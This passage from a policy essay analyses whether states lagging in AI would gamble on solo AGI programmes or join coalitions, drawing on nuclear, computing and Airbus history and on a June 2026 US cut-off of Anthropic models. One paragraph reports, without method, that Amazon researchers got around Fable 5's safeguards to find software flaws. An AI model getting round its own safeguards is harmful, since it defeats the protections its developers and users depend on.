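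A late success was also valuable. A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if its rival has had thousands of them for years. AGI may or may not work this way, and that could change whether a state should go alone. In the earlier example, a solo programme with a 3% chance of winning was worth 2 on average, less than the coalition share of 5. If it also had a 50% chance of a late success worth 10, it would be worth 7, and the state should go alone even though it would almost certainly lose the race.

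### Britain after the Americans stopped sharing

Britain was an early leader in nuclear weapons research. In July 1941, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, a government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. A year later, the responsible minister told Winston Churchill that the project had become so large that Britain should move its design work and staff to the United States. British scientists began arriving at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, in December 1943. In September 1944, Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed in writing that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides chose to end it.

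Britain had merged its nuclear programme into the American one in return for later benefits, which is roughly what an AGI coalition would ask of a lagging state. But in August 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with allies. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) describes several causes, including Republicans who wanted to discredit Roosevelt's secret agreements, military leaders who wanted exclusive control, and a spy scandal involving a British scientist. The United States could break its promise without ever planning to cheat Britain, because Roosevelt, who had made the promise, was dead and Congress had never agreed to it.

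But the joint project had raised Britain's chances of succeeding alone, because British scientists came home with experience of building a bomb. The Americans considered Britain the next most likely country to develop one. An AGI coalition that employed its members' engineers would also train possible rivals, which would give it some reason to keep its promises.

In October 1946, the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, argued that Britain could not afford a uranium enrichment plant, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, is famous for insisting on a British bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", but the quotation comes from an official's recollection on television in 1982. The minutes of the January 1947 meeting that approved the weapon record Bevin's views more mildly. Clement Attlee, the prime minister,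 and five other ministers attended that meeting, but Dalton and Cripps did not.

Bevin's remark makes the decision sound like a matter of pride, and Attlee left out the critics, which suggests that he did not want a careful debate about cost. But Britain also had no comparable offer to refuse. NATO was more than two years away, and the historian Margaret Gowing concluded that Britain could be sure of nuclear protection only if it made its own bomb. The programme was expensive, but it would probably work.

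Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton in November 1957. The next year, the US Congress lifted the ban on nuclear weapons cooperation with Britain, and the two governments signed a new agreement. Developing the weapons alone had probably helped Britain regain the partnership by giving it more to offer, as the bargaining argument would predict. But Britain soon depended on the United States again. It abandoned its Blue Streak rocket in 1960 and planned to buy the American Skybolt missile. When the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain bought Polaris missiles instead, and its defence minister admitted that it could not afford to develop an alternative from scratch.

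### France and Sweden

France was a founding member of NATO but still tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, attributes both the British and the French weapons to doubts about whether the United States would defend Western Europe. This explanation fits France better than Britain, which had decided to build a bomb before the United States committed to that defense. French doubts grew during the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Soviet Union threatened Paris and London with rockets and the United States pressed its allies to withdraw from Egypt.

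France had several chances to share nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958, its defence minister agreed to work on them with West Germany and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement after he returned to power. In December 1962, President Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's, but de Gaulle refused a few weeks later.

That refusal is the closest case in this section to a state turning down a coalition share. Refusing was not a long shot, because France had tested its first bomb nearly three years earlier. The offer was also worth less to France than to Britain, since France did not yet have a warhead that would fit the missile or a submarine to carry it. De Gaulle's main concern was who would control the weapons. A British Academy text finds almost no trace in British debates of what it calls "straight Gaullisme", the belief that a great historic nation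 should not ultimately rely on anyone else. A government that holds this belief might reject a large share of AGI if another country could take it away.

Sweden made the opposite choice, even though it had a good chance of success. Its military began studying nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Japan. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), its defence research agency concluded in 1955 that it could build a weapon if it had plutonium, and designed a programme to produce 100 tactical weapons for the battlefield. By 1968, Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010), although it still lacked a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel and a secure supply of heavy water for its reactors. That August, it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up its pursuit of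 nuclear weapons.

The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured a Swedish bomb, but his party was divided, so he kept postponing the decision. Research continued under the name "protection research", officially meant to help Sweden defend itself against nuclear attack. The delay gave opponents time to organise. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported a bomb and 36% opposed it, but by 1965 only 17% were in favour and 69% were opposed. The armed forces lost enthusiasm too, partly because the air force feared that a bomb would take money from its new fighter aircraft.

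The United States influenced the decision without publicly promising anything. It sold Sweden missile technology and lowered the price of enriched uranium for civilian reactors, on the condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. The lower price made Sweden's own reactor design uneconomic, though that design was better suited to producing plutonium for bombs. A 1960 American policy document said that the United States should be ready to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Jonter found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government about this policy, but Swedish commanders came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden.

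Sweden could wait because a nuclear bomb built in 1970 would have been about as useful as one built in 1960. But a state that is behind in AI and postpones a decision about AGI for ten years might find that another country has already won.

### When a guarantee replaced a bomb

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, used a statistical analysis of many countries and a study of South Korea to show that a guarantee of protection makes its recipient significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Narang likewise credits American alliances with keeping Japan, Taiwan and South Korea from pursuing them. But South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure. A guarantee can therefore work partly as a threat, because the protector can withdraw it from an ally that builds a bomb.

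The timing and credibility of a security guarantee seem to matter. NATO came too late to prevent Britain's nuclear programme, and de Gaulle did not trust it enough to give up France's. Sweden's generals counted on protection that nobody had promised them. An "insurance hedger" is a state that keeps the option of building a bomb in case its protector abandons it. *US security assurances and nuclear weapon proliferation* (2024) quotes a passage that calls France the only insurance hedger so far to have built its own deterrent and warns that France may not be the last.

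A state can also come to doubt an ally that has protected it for decades. In 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol's comments about South Korea's ability to build nuclear weapons brought a long-running debate to the presidential level, according to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*. The threat from North Korea was the main reason, but doubts about American protection contributed. The debate calmed somewhat but did not end after Washington and Seoul strengthened their cooperation that year.

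An ally that begins to doubt its protector can still start or resume a nuclear programme if it has kept its engineers and reactors, but a country that has given up its AGI programme might be too late.

### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In 1964, the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, so users had to write much of their own software. The Soviet Union also made fewer computers, about 1,300 digital machines in 1972 compared with more than 20,000 in the United States, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

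Soviet officials had three main options: develop their own designs further, copy IBM, or work with the European companies ICL and Siemens, whose machines used technology licensed from another American firm. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, the recommendation to copy IBM's architecture (the basic rules by which software controls a machine) came in January 1967. In 1969, a deputy chief designer proposed switching to the European machines because the companies were ready to help. Ministers and scientists rejected this in December, largely because IBM had more software and the project was already under way.

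The history's author had opposed the switch but later became the project's chief designer, so the history may be too favourable to the decision. According to it, nobody proposed an alternative in January 1967. But Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) used declassified archives in *How IBM Won* and concluded that the authorities ignored alternatives from leading scientists. The dates are also uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet academic revealed the plan to copy IBM about five years before its official date of December 1969.

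The Soviet Union made the cautious choice when it copied IBM's computers. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes the desire to eliminate risk as an even more important reason than the large supply of IBM software. Some Soviet experts thought copying was degrading, but they lost the argument, which shows that national pride does not always lead a state that is behind to gamble.

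Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to help the Soviet Union design and build the machines, which were called Ryad. The CIA says they joined reluctantly, because they had their own computer programmes and did not want to depend more on Moscow. The Russian history describes growing interest, and says Bulgaria started building 14 factories in the hope of exporting to the Soviet Union. Both accounts could be true, since a weak ally may dislike an arrangement and still try to profit from it.

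Copying an existing design was safe but still expensive. In 1967, a leading Soviet academician estimated that development would cost 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, whereas IBM had spent about $5 billion. The official rate makes this comparison unreliable, but the Soviet Union clearly still had to pay to learn how to manufacture the design it copied. By 1973, the project was at least three years late because of poor coordination and shortages of good components. Soviet planners had apparently hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryad computers a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred.

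The Soviet lag in computers was about seven years in the mid-1970s, and in 1980 the CIA expected it to grow. The agency predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. This resembles Cabral's argument that a laggard which follows the leader's path can't catch up. In this case, though, the gap grew, because IBM had moved on to newer machines by the time the copies were ready. Copying still may not have been a mistake, since an original Soviet design would have needed the same scarce components and come with much less software.

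### Japan's Fifth Generation project

By 1982, Japanese companies made good mainframe computers, many of them compatible with IBM's, but they had to follow whatever IBM did next and were weaker in software. That year, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a different kind of computer, a "fifth generation" that would reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. If this had become the standard way to build intelligent machines, Japan would have led the field.

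The project spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. It trained many researchers and produced working parallel computers, but no successful commercial product. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that special machines for logic lost their advantage. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry gave its software away. Most later progress in AI came instead from systems that learn from large amounts of data.

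This is the clearest example here of a state choosing a riskier method because it was behind. But the bet was small, at about ¥5 billion a year in one of the world's largest economies, and Japanese companies kept selling IBM-compatible machines. Failure left Japan about where it would have been anyway. A state that is behind in AI could do something similar by joining a coalition and funding a few unusual research projects at home, if the coalition's rules allowed it.

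### Airbus

In the 1960s, American companies sold most of the large airliners outside the communist countries. European firms could build good aircraft, but each had a small home market and could not easily pay for a new large jet. In 1967, Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop one together. Britain and France would each do 37.5% of the work, and West Germany 25%.

Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell, although the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. France and West Germany continued and founded Airbus the next year. Britain's doubts seemed justified in the mid-1970s, when Airbus went more than a year with almost no new orders. Sales then improved, and Britain rejoined in 1979 with a 20% stake, a little over half its original share, having avoided much of the early risk. The other members put their need for British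 money and skills ahead of punishing Britain for leaving, and an AGI coalition might likewise accept a latecomer that was useful to it.

Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, more than 30 years after its founding. Government loans, some of which the World Trade Organization later ruled were illegal subsidies, helped it survive until then. An airliner maker can spend three decades catching up because airlines want a second supplier and keep buying new aircraft. If the first AGI gave its owner lasting dominance, a slow coalition would have no such chance to catch up.

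Airbus also differs from most of the proposed AGI projects because all its members were behind and the leader was outside the project. No partner could dominate the others as the United States could with 52% of the votes in Forethought's proposal. The benefits were also easy to divide, because one country could make wings and another fuselages. For middle powers, a joint AI project without either superpower might be more comparable to Airbus. They would keep more control than in an American-led project, but would have a smaller chance of reaching AGI first.

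Pooling resources with other states has also failed. In 1962, Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, which discouraged a new British government from cancelling the project in 1964. The aircraft worked, but only the two countries' own airlines bought it, and they flew just 14. A binding promise makes a coalition more reliable, but it can also trap members in a bad project.

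### Whether any of them accepted low odds

The table groups the cases by what each state did. It also shows how likely success seemed and what the state would have had left after failing, the two facts that matter most for gambling for resurrection.

| Case | Response | Apparent chance of success | Position after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1947 | Solo attempt | Good | No certain nuclear protection |
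| France, 1950s and 1960s | Solo attempt | Good | NATO membership |
| Sweden, until 1968 | Prepared a solo attempt, then stopped | Good | Neutrality and possible American help |
| Soviet Union, late 1960s | Copying, with help from allies | Good, because IBM's design worked | Its older computers |
| Japan, 1982 | Different path | Low for its most ambitious goals | A strong computer industry |
| Airbus partners, from 1967 | Pooling | Uncertain | Work on smaller or American aircraft |

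Only Japan plainly accepted low odds, and it risked little. Britain came closest to having nothing to lose, but it had a good chance of success. No state in the table accepted low odds when its alternative was hopeless, and none turned down a credible offer of a valuable share to gamble on low odds.

The ratings of success are rough judgements made after the event, and knowing the result affects them. Anyone assessing Airbus in 1976 would probably have called it a failing challenge to Boeing. The British and French nuclear programmes look like safe bets now partly because they worked. A better test would use estimates that officials wrote down before making their decisions, but the best-known records are of arguments about cost, independence and prestige, and ministers seldom gave numerical estimates of their chances.

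Famous cases may also leave out the worst gambles. Libya might be a better example of a state accepting low odds, because it tried for decades to acquire nuclear weapons with few of the necessary engineers. It gave up its programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Leaders who consider giving up an AGI programme may remember Libya's example as well as Sweden's.

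Six cases are too few to rule out that such gambles are common. Even if 39% of lagging states would refuse a good share for a long shot, a random sample of six would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. These six are also not a random sample. In most of them second place was worth having, so those governments had less reason to gamble than a state that expected the winner of an AGI race to take everything.

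## What states behind in AI are doing

Governments that are behind in AI are already spending money and choosing partners, so their conduct can be compared with what we would expect if they were gambling for resurrection. Hedging and fast following are more cautious strategies. A state that hedges keeps several suppliers and partners so that losing one doesn't ruin it. A fast follower waits for the leader to find out what works, then copies it more cheaply.

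| | Gambling | Hedging | Fast following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Large, and concentrated on one national attempt with low odds | Spread over several smaller projects | Mostly on copying and using proven methods |
| Partners | Refuses a junior place in a joint project | Joins several groups, even rival ones | Stays close enough to the leader to learn from it |
| If the gap grows | Takes more risk | Looks for more suppliers and bargaining power | Copies faster, or settles for using others' systems |

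The comparison can't be complete, because no lagging state is known to have been offered a share in an AGI project. Lagging states have had access to American AI models, and in June 2026 they learned how easily they could lose it.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On June 9, the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so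 it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. It also says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that government researchers considered the safeguards extremely strong, though this is the company's own account. On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

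OpenAI faced similar pressure. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the US government's request. The government later dropped that restriction too, but *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) describes the rules for releasing advanced models as still ad hoc.

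Allies reacted angrily to the ban. The Edge Singapore quotes a German member of the European Parliament as saying the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

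### What the cut-off did to American promises

In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) argues that the US government wasn't trying to hurt its allies. He thinks it was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. If he is right, good relations with Washington offer little protection to a country considering a coalition share, because officials there can cut off an ally without thinking about it. Britain lost its nuclear partnership in a similar way in 1946, when Congress passed a law for reasons that had little to do with Britain.

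The episode should therefore make a government less confident that the United States will keep a promise, which lowers the break-even probability. In the example with a share of 5, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, a state that thinks the promise is 90% reliable should go alone if its chance of success is above 5.5%. If the cut-off reduced its trust to 60%, the break-even probability would fall to 4%, so a state with a 5% chance could switch to going alone. A middle power with a 0.5% chance should still take the share, even if it thinks the promise is almost worthless, because its own programme would be worth less than it cost.

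There are also reasons not to read too much into 18 days without a commercial product. Anthropic's customers had no treaty, votes or equity, and a coalition could put computers on its members' own territory. While Fable was still unavailable, Leicht told 80,000 Hours in an interview that American companies had lost access too, so allied companies were no worse off than their American competitors. That stopped being true for Mythos on June 26, when American organisations regained access first. On June 30, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its international partners.

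Leicht's preferred response is a deal he calls compute-for-access. A middle power would quickly build a large data centre for an American AI company. In return, the company would promise to sell its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. This would give the company a reason to lobby Washington against another cut-off. But he admits that a broader technology agreement between Britain and the United States went badly. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed out of part of a planned data centre project.

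### A $500 billion alternative

*The Moonshot* describes what a serious attempt to escape this dependence would take. Leicht reasons that if the best AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally can rely on the United States, a country needs its own frontier system (one as capable as the best available), almost regardless of what it must give up to get one. He says nobody disputes this logic, but that critics, including him, doubt its two assumptions.

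He also argues that no single middle power could do it. Middle powers' capital markets are too small, so governments would have to pay, and none could afford it or withstand American pressure alone. His coalition would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security and might do better dealing with it directly.

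Leicht writes that readers can take the essay as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum, which defeats an idea by showing what it would require. He told 80,000 Hours that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Members would hand over their money on the first day and could never get it back, so they would gain nothing by leaving. The money would fund a laboratory run like a private company, and each government would deal with the laboratory through one representative who understood the technology.

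The project would cost $125 billion a year, which is high but not impossible. If the European Union paid for everything, that would be roughly 0.7% of its annual output. Leicht still doubts that any finance ministry would happily pay its share, since the project might fail and has no clear way to earn the money back. He compares it to a warplane, which a government buys for protection without expecting a profit. The comparison is imperfect because a government can be confident that a warplane will work when it buys one.

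Supporters of Leicht's project would accept a high risk of failure because they consider dependence a defeat, which is the central feature of gambling for resurrection. But the countries would gamble together, and each would have to give up some control to the others. A state that insisted on controlling its own AI might reject this coalition for the same reason it rejected an American one.

Washington could also make the project much harder, because the laboratory would need American chips and, at first, American AI systems that write code. A government that trusts the United States less should expect less from an American share, but also a lower chance of success for any programme that needs American supplies. Leicht thinks the coalition could threaten to withhold the equipment and memory that American chip companies buy from Europe and Asia. He also suspects Americans might let the project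 buy chips because they wouldn't take it seriously until it was too late to stop.

He thinks a slower copy of the American models wouldn't solve the problem. If a lead of a few months gives the United States a growing advantage, a system four months behind comes too late. A follower that learns from the leader's models also needs the leader to keep releasing them. One that works independently would spend almost as much as the leader and always have a worse product.

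### Testing the coalition first

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts much of Leicht's argument but proposes a cheaper first step. Middle powers would combine their control over essential supplies, such as Dutch chip-printing machines, South Korean memory and Canadian energy, and use it to bargain for access to American models. Members might leave under American pressure, but the larger project has the same weakness, so it would be better to find out before spending $500 billion.

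Leicht estimates that six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would become scarcer and the American lead would grow. Suppose a six-month trial would reveal whether the coalition could hold together. The members would then spend $600 billion if it holds and very little if it collapses, instead of $500 billion in either case. The trial therefore lowers the expected cost if the chance of collapse is above one in six. The chance seems likely to be higher than that, given how many of the proposed members Leicht expects to stay out.

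Shared bargaining power may be weak, though. guywj concedes that the Netherlands gained almost nothing from its monopoly on chip-making machines in export-control negotiations, because the United States could pressure it over trade, finance and security. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers.

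### When a gamble would pay

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) argues that the right strategy depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-source models. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

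They don't calculate when a solo programme would be worthwhile, but the break-even formula can be adapted to their two variables. Everyone can use the cheap systems, so only the extra value of the best system matters. The table assumes that a coalition member gets 5% of this extra value, a loser gets none, and a solo programme costs 1. The extra values in the table are invented.

| Progress | Gap | Extra value of the best system | Break-even if the share is reliable | Break-even if the promise is worthless |
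| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Large | 100 | 6% | 1% |
| Slow | Large | 50 | 7% | 2% |
| Fast | Small | 10 | 15% | 10% |
| Slow | Small | 5 | 25% | 20% |

When the gap is small, a state has little reason to gamble even if it completely distrusts the coalition, because it can get a system that is nearly as good for almost nothing. It would do better to spend its money on using AI.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast, the gap is large, and one company or a small group builds advanced systems that others can't easily copy. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the United States to increasingly restrict access in this scenario. The break-even probability is lowest here, but so is a lagging state's chance of success. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI automates most of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power might therefore need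 only a 1% chance of success to justify going alone, but have a smaller chance than that.

A gamble is more plausible when the gap is large but progress is slow. The break-even probability is almost as low, and the state has time to train engineers, build data centres and recover from mistakes, as Airbus did. If a government considered all four scenarios equally likely and had the same chance of success in each, that chance would have to be at least about 7.4% to justify turning down a reliable share.

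Even for Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some middle powers try to become suppliers that the United States can't do without, a position they think would be useful in almost every future. They are open to big bets, and give as examples Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in infrastructure for electric cars in the 2010s. Both were bets on one industry that other countries would need, which is much less ambitious than trying to win a race to AGI.

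Forethought reaches a similar conclusion from a more extreme forecast, in which the United States might end up producing 99% of the world's output. It advises friendly middle powers to help the United States beat China and to secure continued access to AI in return. So a state that believes the winner will take nearly everything doesn't always gamble. If it has almost no chance of winning, it may try harder to stay on the winner's side.

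### Where the money is going

By 2026, the governments of about 46 countries were funding some 135 "sovereign AI" projects, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). The term covers anything from a national language model to a data centre, and most of these projects are not attempts to reach AGI first. The table compares four of the better-known programmes with Leicht's hypothetical one.

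| Programme | Scale | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money, plus a hoped-for €20 billion or more from investors | Up to seven large computing centres |
| Japan's Noetra | About 27,500 Nvidia chips | Models for robots and industry |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Investment in AI companies |
| Stargate UAE | $20 billion | A data centre project with OpenAI |
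| Leicht's coalition | $500 billion and about 3 million chips | A frontier model |

The European programme is the best test of whether a shock makes governments gamble. In February 2025, the EU announced a goal of €20 billion for gigafactories. When it invited bids on July 30, 2026, seven weeks after the American order, it offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money. Brookings notes that the public commitment fell over those 18 months, while five American companies might spend more than $700 billion in 2026. If the EU were taking more risk as the gap grew, it should have raised its commitment. But budgets change slowly, so the June cut-off could still affect later ones.

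Japan's Noetra has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans a multimodal model around the 2028 financial year and a model for robots around 2030. South Korea funds several groups of companies that compete to build national models. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Japan and South Korea are both building on industries where they are already strong, and both remain close to the United States.

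Britain is even more open about relying on others. The blog post *Sovereign Compute* describes a strategy of working with Anthropic and Nvidia wherever Britain can't compete. The United Arab Emirates presents its project as sovereign, but the investor Nathan Benaich argues in Fortune (2025) that it depends entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the Emirates and India that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China either.

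France and Saudi Arabia, which look most like gamblers at first sight, both rely on American companies for their AI efforts. France supports Mistral, the best-known European developer of AI models, and Business Standard reported in October 2026 that its newest model outperformed some advanced Chinese ones. But Mistral uses Nvidia's chips, has Microsoft as a financier and customer, and earns money by running other companies' models. Saudi Arabia wants to be an AI superpower by 2030, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), but its strategy depends on major deals with American companies.

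None of the public budgets or official plans described here commits the money these countries would need for a solo attempt at AGI. A government could be running such a programme in secret, but it would struggle to hide the purchase of millions of chips and the electricity to run them.

### Smaller bets on different methods

A state can also make a small gamble by trying a method the leader has neglected. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations before an AI summit in India in February 2026, recommends this to the EU and other middle powers. It cites leading experts who think the current way of developing AI may soon reach its limits. Middle powers could look for alternatives together, such as AI that understands and acts in the physical world. Even if the experts are wrong, the research might make AI cheaper.

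In November 2025, France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative to raise public and private money for breakthroughs, with the support of 30 leading researchers.

This resembles the choice of Cabral's laggard, but in that model the laggard needs an alternative almost as promising as the leader's path, and Leicht doesn't think there is one. He argues that there is only one known way to build a frontier model, so a country that wants one should copy the leading laboratories as closely as possible. ECFR itself expects that a new method would still need a great deal of computing power. So a better method would not be enough, because the United States and China could adopt it and run it on far more chips.

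The Franco-German initiative is a gamble in that it probably won't produce a breakthrough. But as with Japan's Fifth Generation project, its sponsors would lose little if it failed, and they haven't had to turn down anything else to pay for it.

### Pooling without trying to win

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing centres and research, while each decides how to use the results. The coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where governments may not want a foreign supplier in control, whatever it charges. It would keep buying American chips and use Chinese open models where that was safe.

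Brookings estimates that this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing European and national funds can provide. It suggests filling part of the gap through ordinary government purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, so reserving even 1% for the coalition's products would create a market of €20 billion a year. Companies could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with its first customers' orders. Gaia-X, an earlier European attempt to build shared cloud computing, had little money and nobody responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

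The price is in the same range as Leicht's, but a coalition that failed to produce the world's best model could still own useful data centres and industrial software. Having those to fall back on would make its members less like an insolvent thrift.

So far, middle powers have cooperated more through statements than through funding. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier AI models. Norway and Finland led it, and the signatories included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain didn't sign, although its prime minister promised at the United Nations to lead work on a global agreement. Limits on the leading state's models could help a lagging state without requiring it to gamble, but a joint statement doesn't oblige anyone to accept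 them.

### Joining both sides

Some countries have avoided choosing between the superpowers. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan's AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. Three weeks later, he went to Shanghai to make Kazakhstan a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, along with 28 other countries. Kazakhstan has also signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, while accepting growing Chinese investment.

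Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and says it wants to benefit from both groups. Singapore is considering joining, and Anthropic is setting up an office there. The Saudi AI company Humain has a deal for Nvidia's chips and a platform built on a Chinese open model. Japan is firmly on the American side but, according to a Japanese professor, won't reject cheaper Chinese models for less sensitive work.

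This is hedging, meant to reduce variance. If each superpower had a one-in-five chance of cutting a country off, and the two decisions were independent, the country would have only a one-in-25 chance of losing both suppliers. But the decisions may not be independent. The US State Department has warned that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantial part in a rival vision for AI. Joining the Chinese group could therefore make the US more likely to cut a country off, and a country that hedged too openly might lose the better of its two suppliers.

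### China, the nearest follower

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In June, Axios reported that China was getting closer to having a competitor to Mythos, and that its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, already rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next model down from Fable. In October, Business Standard still described China as trailing.

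According to Brookings, private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state spends and what large companies spend from their own funds. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. China has stayed fairly close to the United States with much less private investment, which would be hard to explain if it were relying on one desperate bet.

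Part of the explanation is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, says that laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly used distillation to close much of the gap. American officials and companies make the same accusation, which Beijing rejects.

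China's official plans also emphasise using AI widely. The cabinet's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The current five-year plan gives AI-powered robots a central place, and China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A country with this strategy can gain a lot from AI even if it never builds the best model.

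Giving models away would be an odd choice for a country that expected the winner to take everything, because its rivals can use them too. It makes more sense for a country that is behind, which can attract users abroad and make the leader's product less valuable. But Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release their models, so the practice may be weak evidence of what the government believes.

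In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less. This is one engineer's opinion, and overtaking American companies isn't the same as reaching AGI first. But if China's leaders accepted a figure of 20%, going alone wouldn't be a gamble for resurrection, because in the running example it would be worth 19, nearly four times the share of 5.

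A coalition that wanted to recruit China might therefore have to offer it close to a fifth of the benefits, which none of the founding members in Forethought's proposal is likely to suggest. Nobody has offered China a generous share, and it has founded its own organisation.

China's incentives could change if American companies learned to prevent distillation. Winter-Levy and colleagues include this in their Chokepoint World scenario, in which the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. China could no longer stay close by copying American models, so its government would have to choose between falling further behind, finding its own way to keep up and trying to stop the American project. China would have more ways to take a risk than any middle power because it has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry and, in Leicht's view, could make its own chips within a few years if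 the United States stopped selling them.
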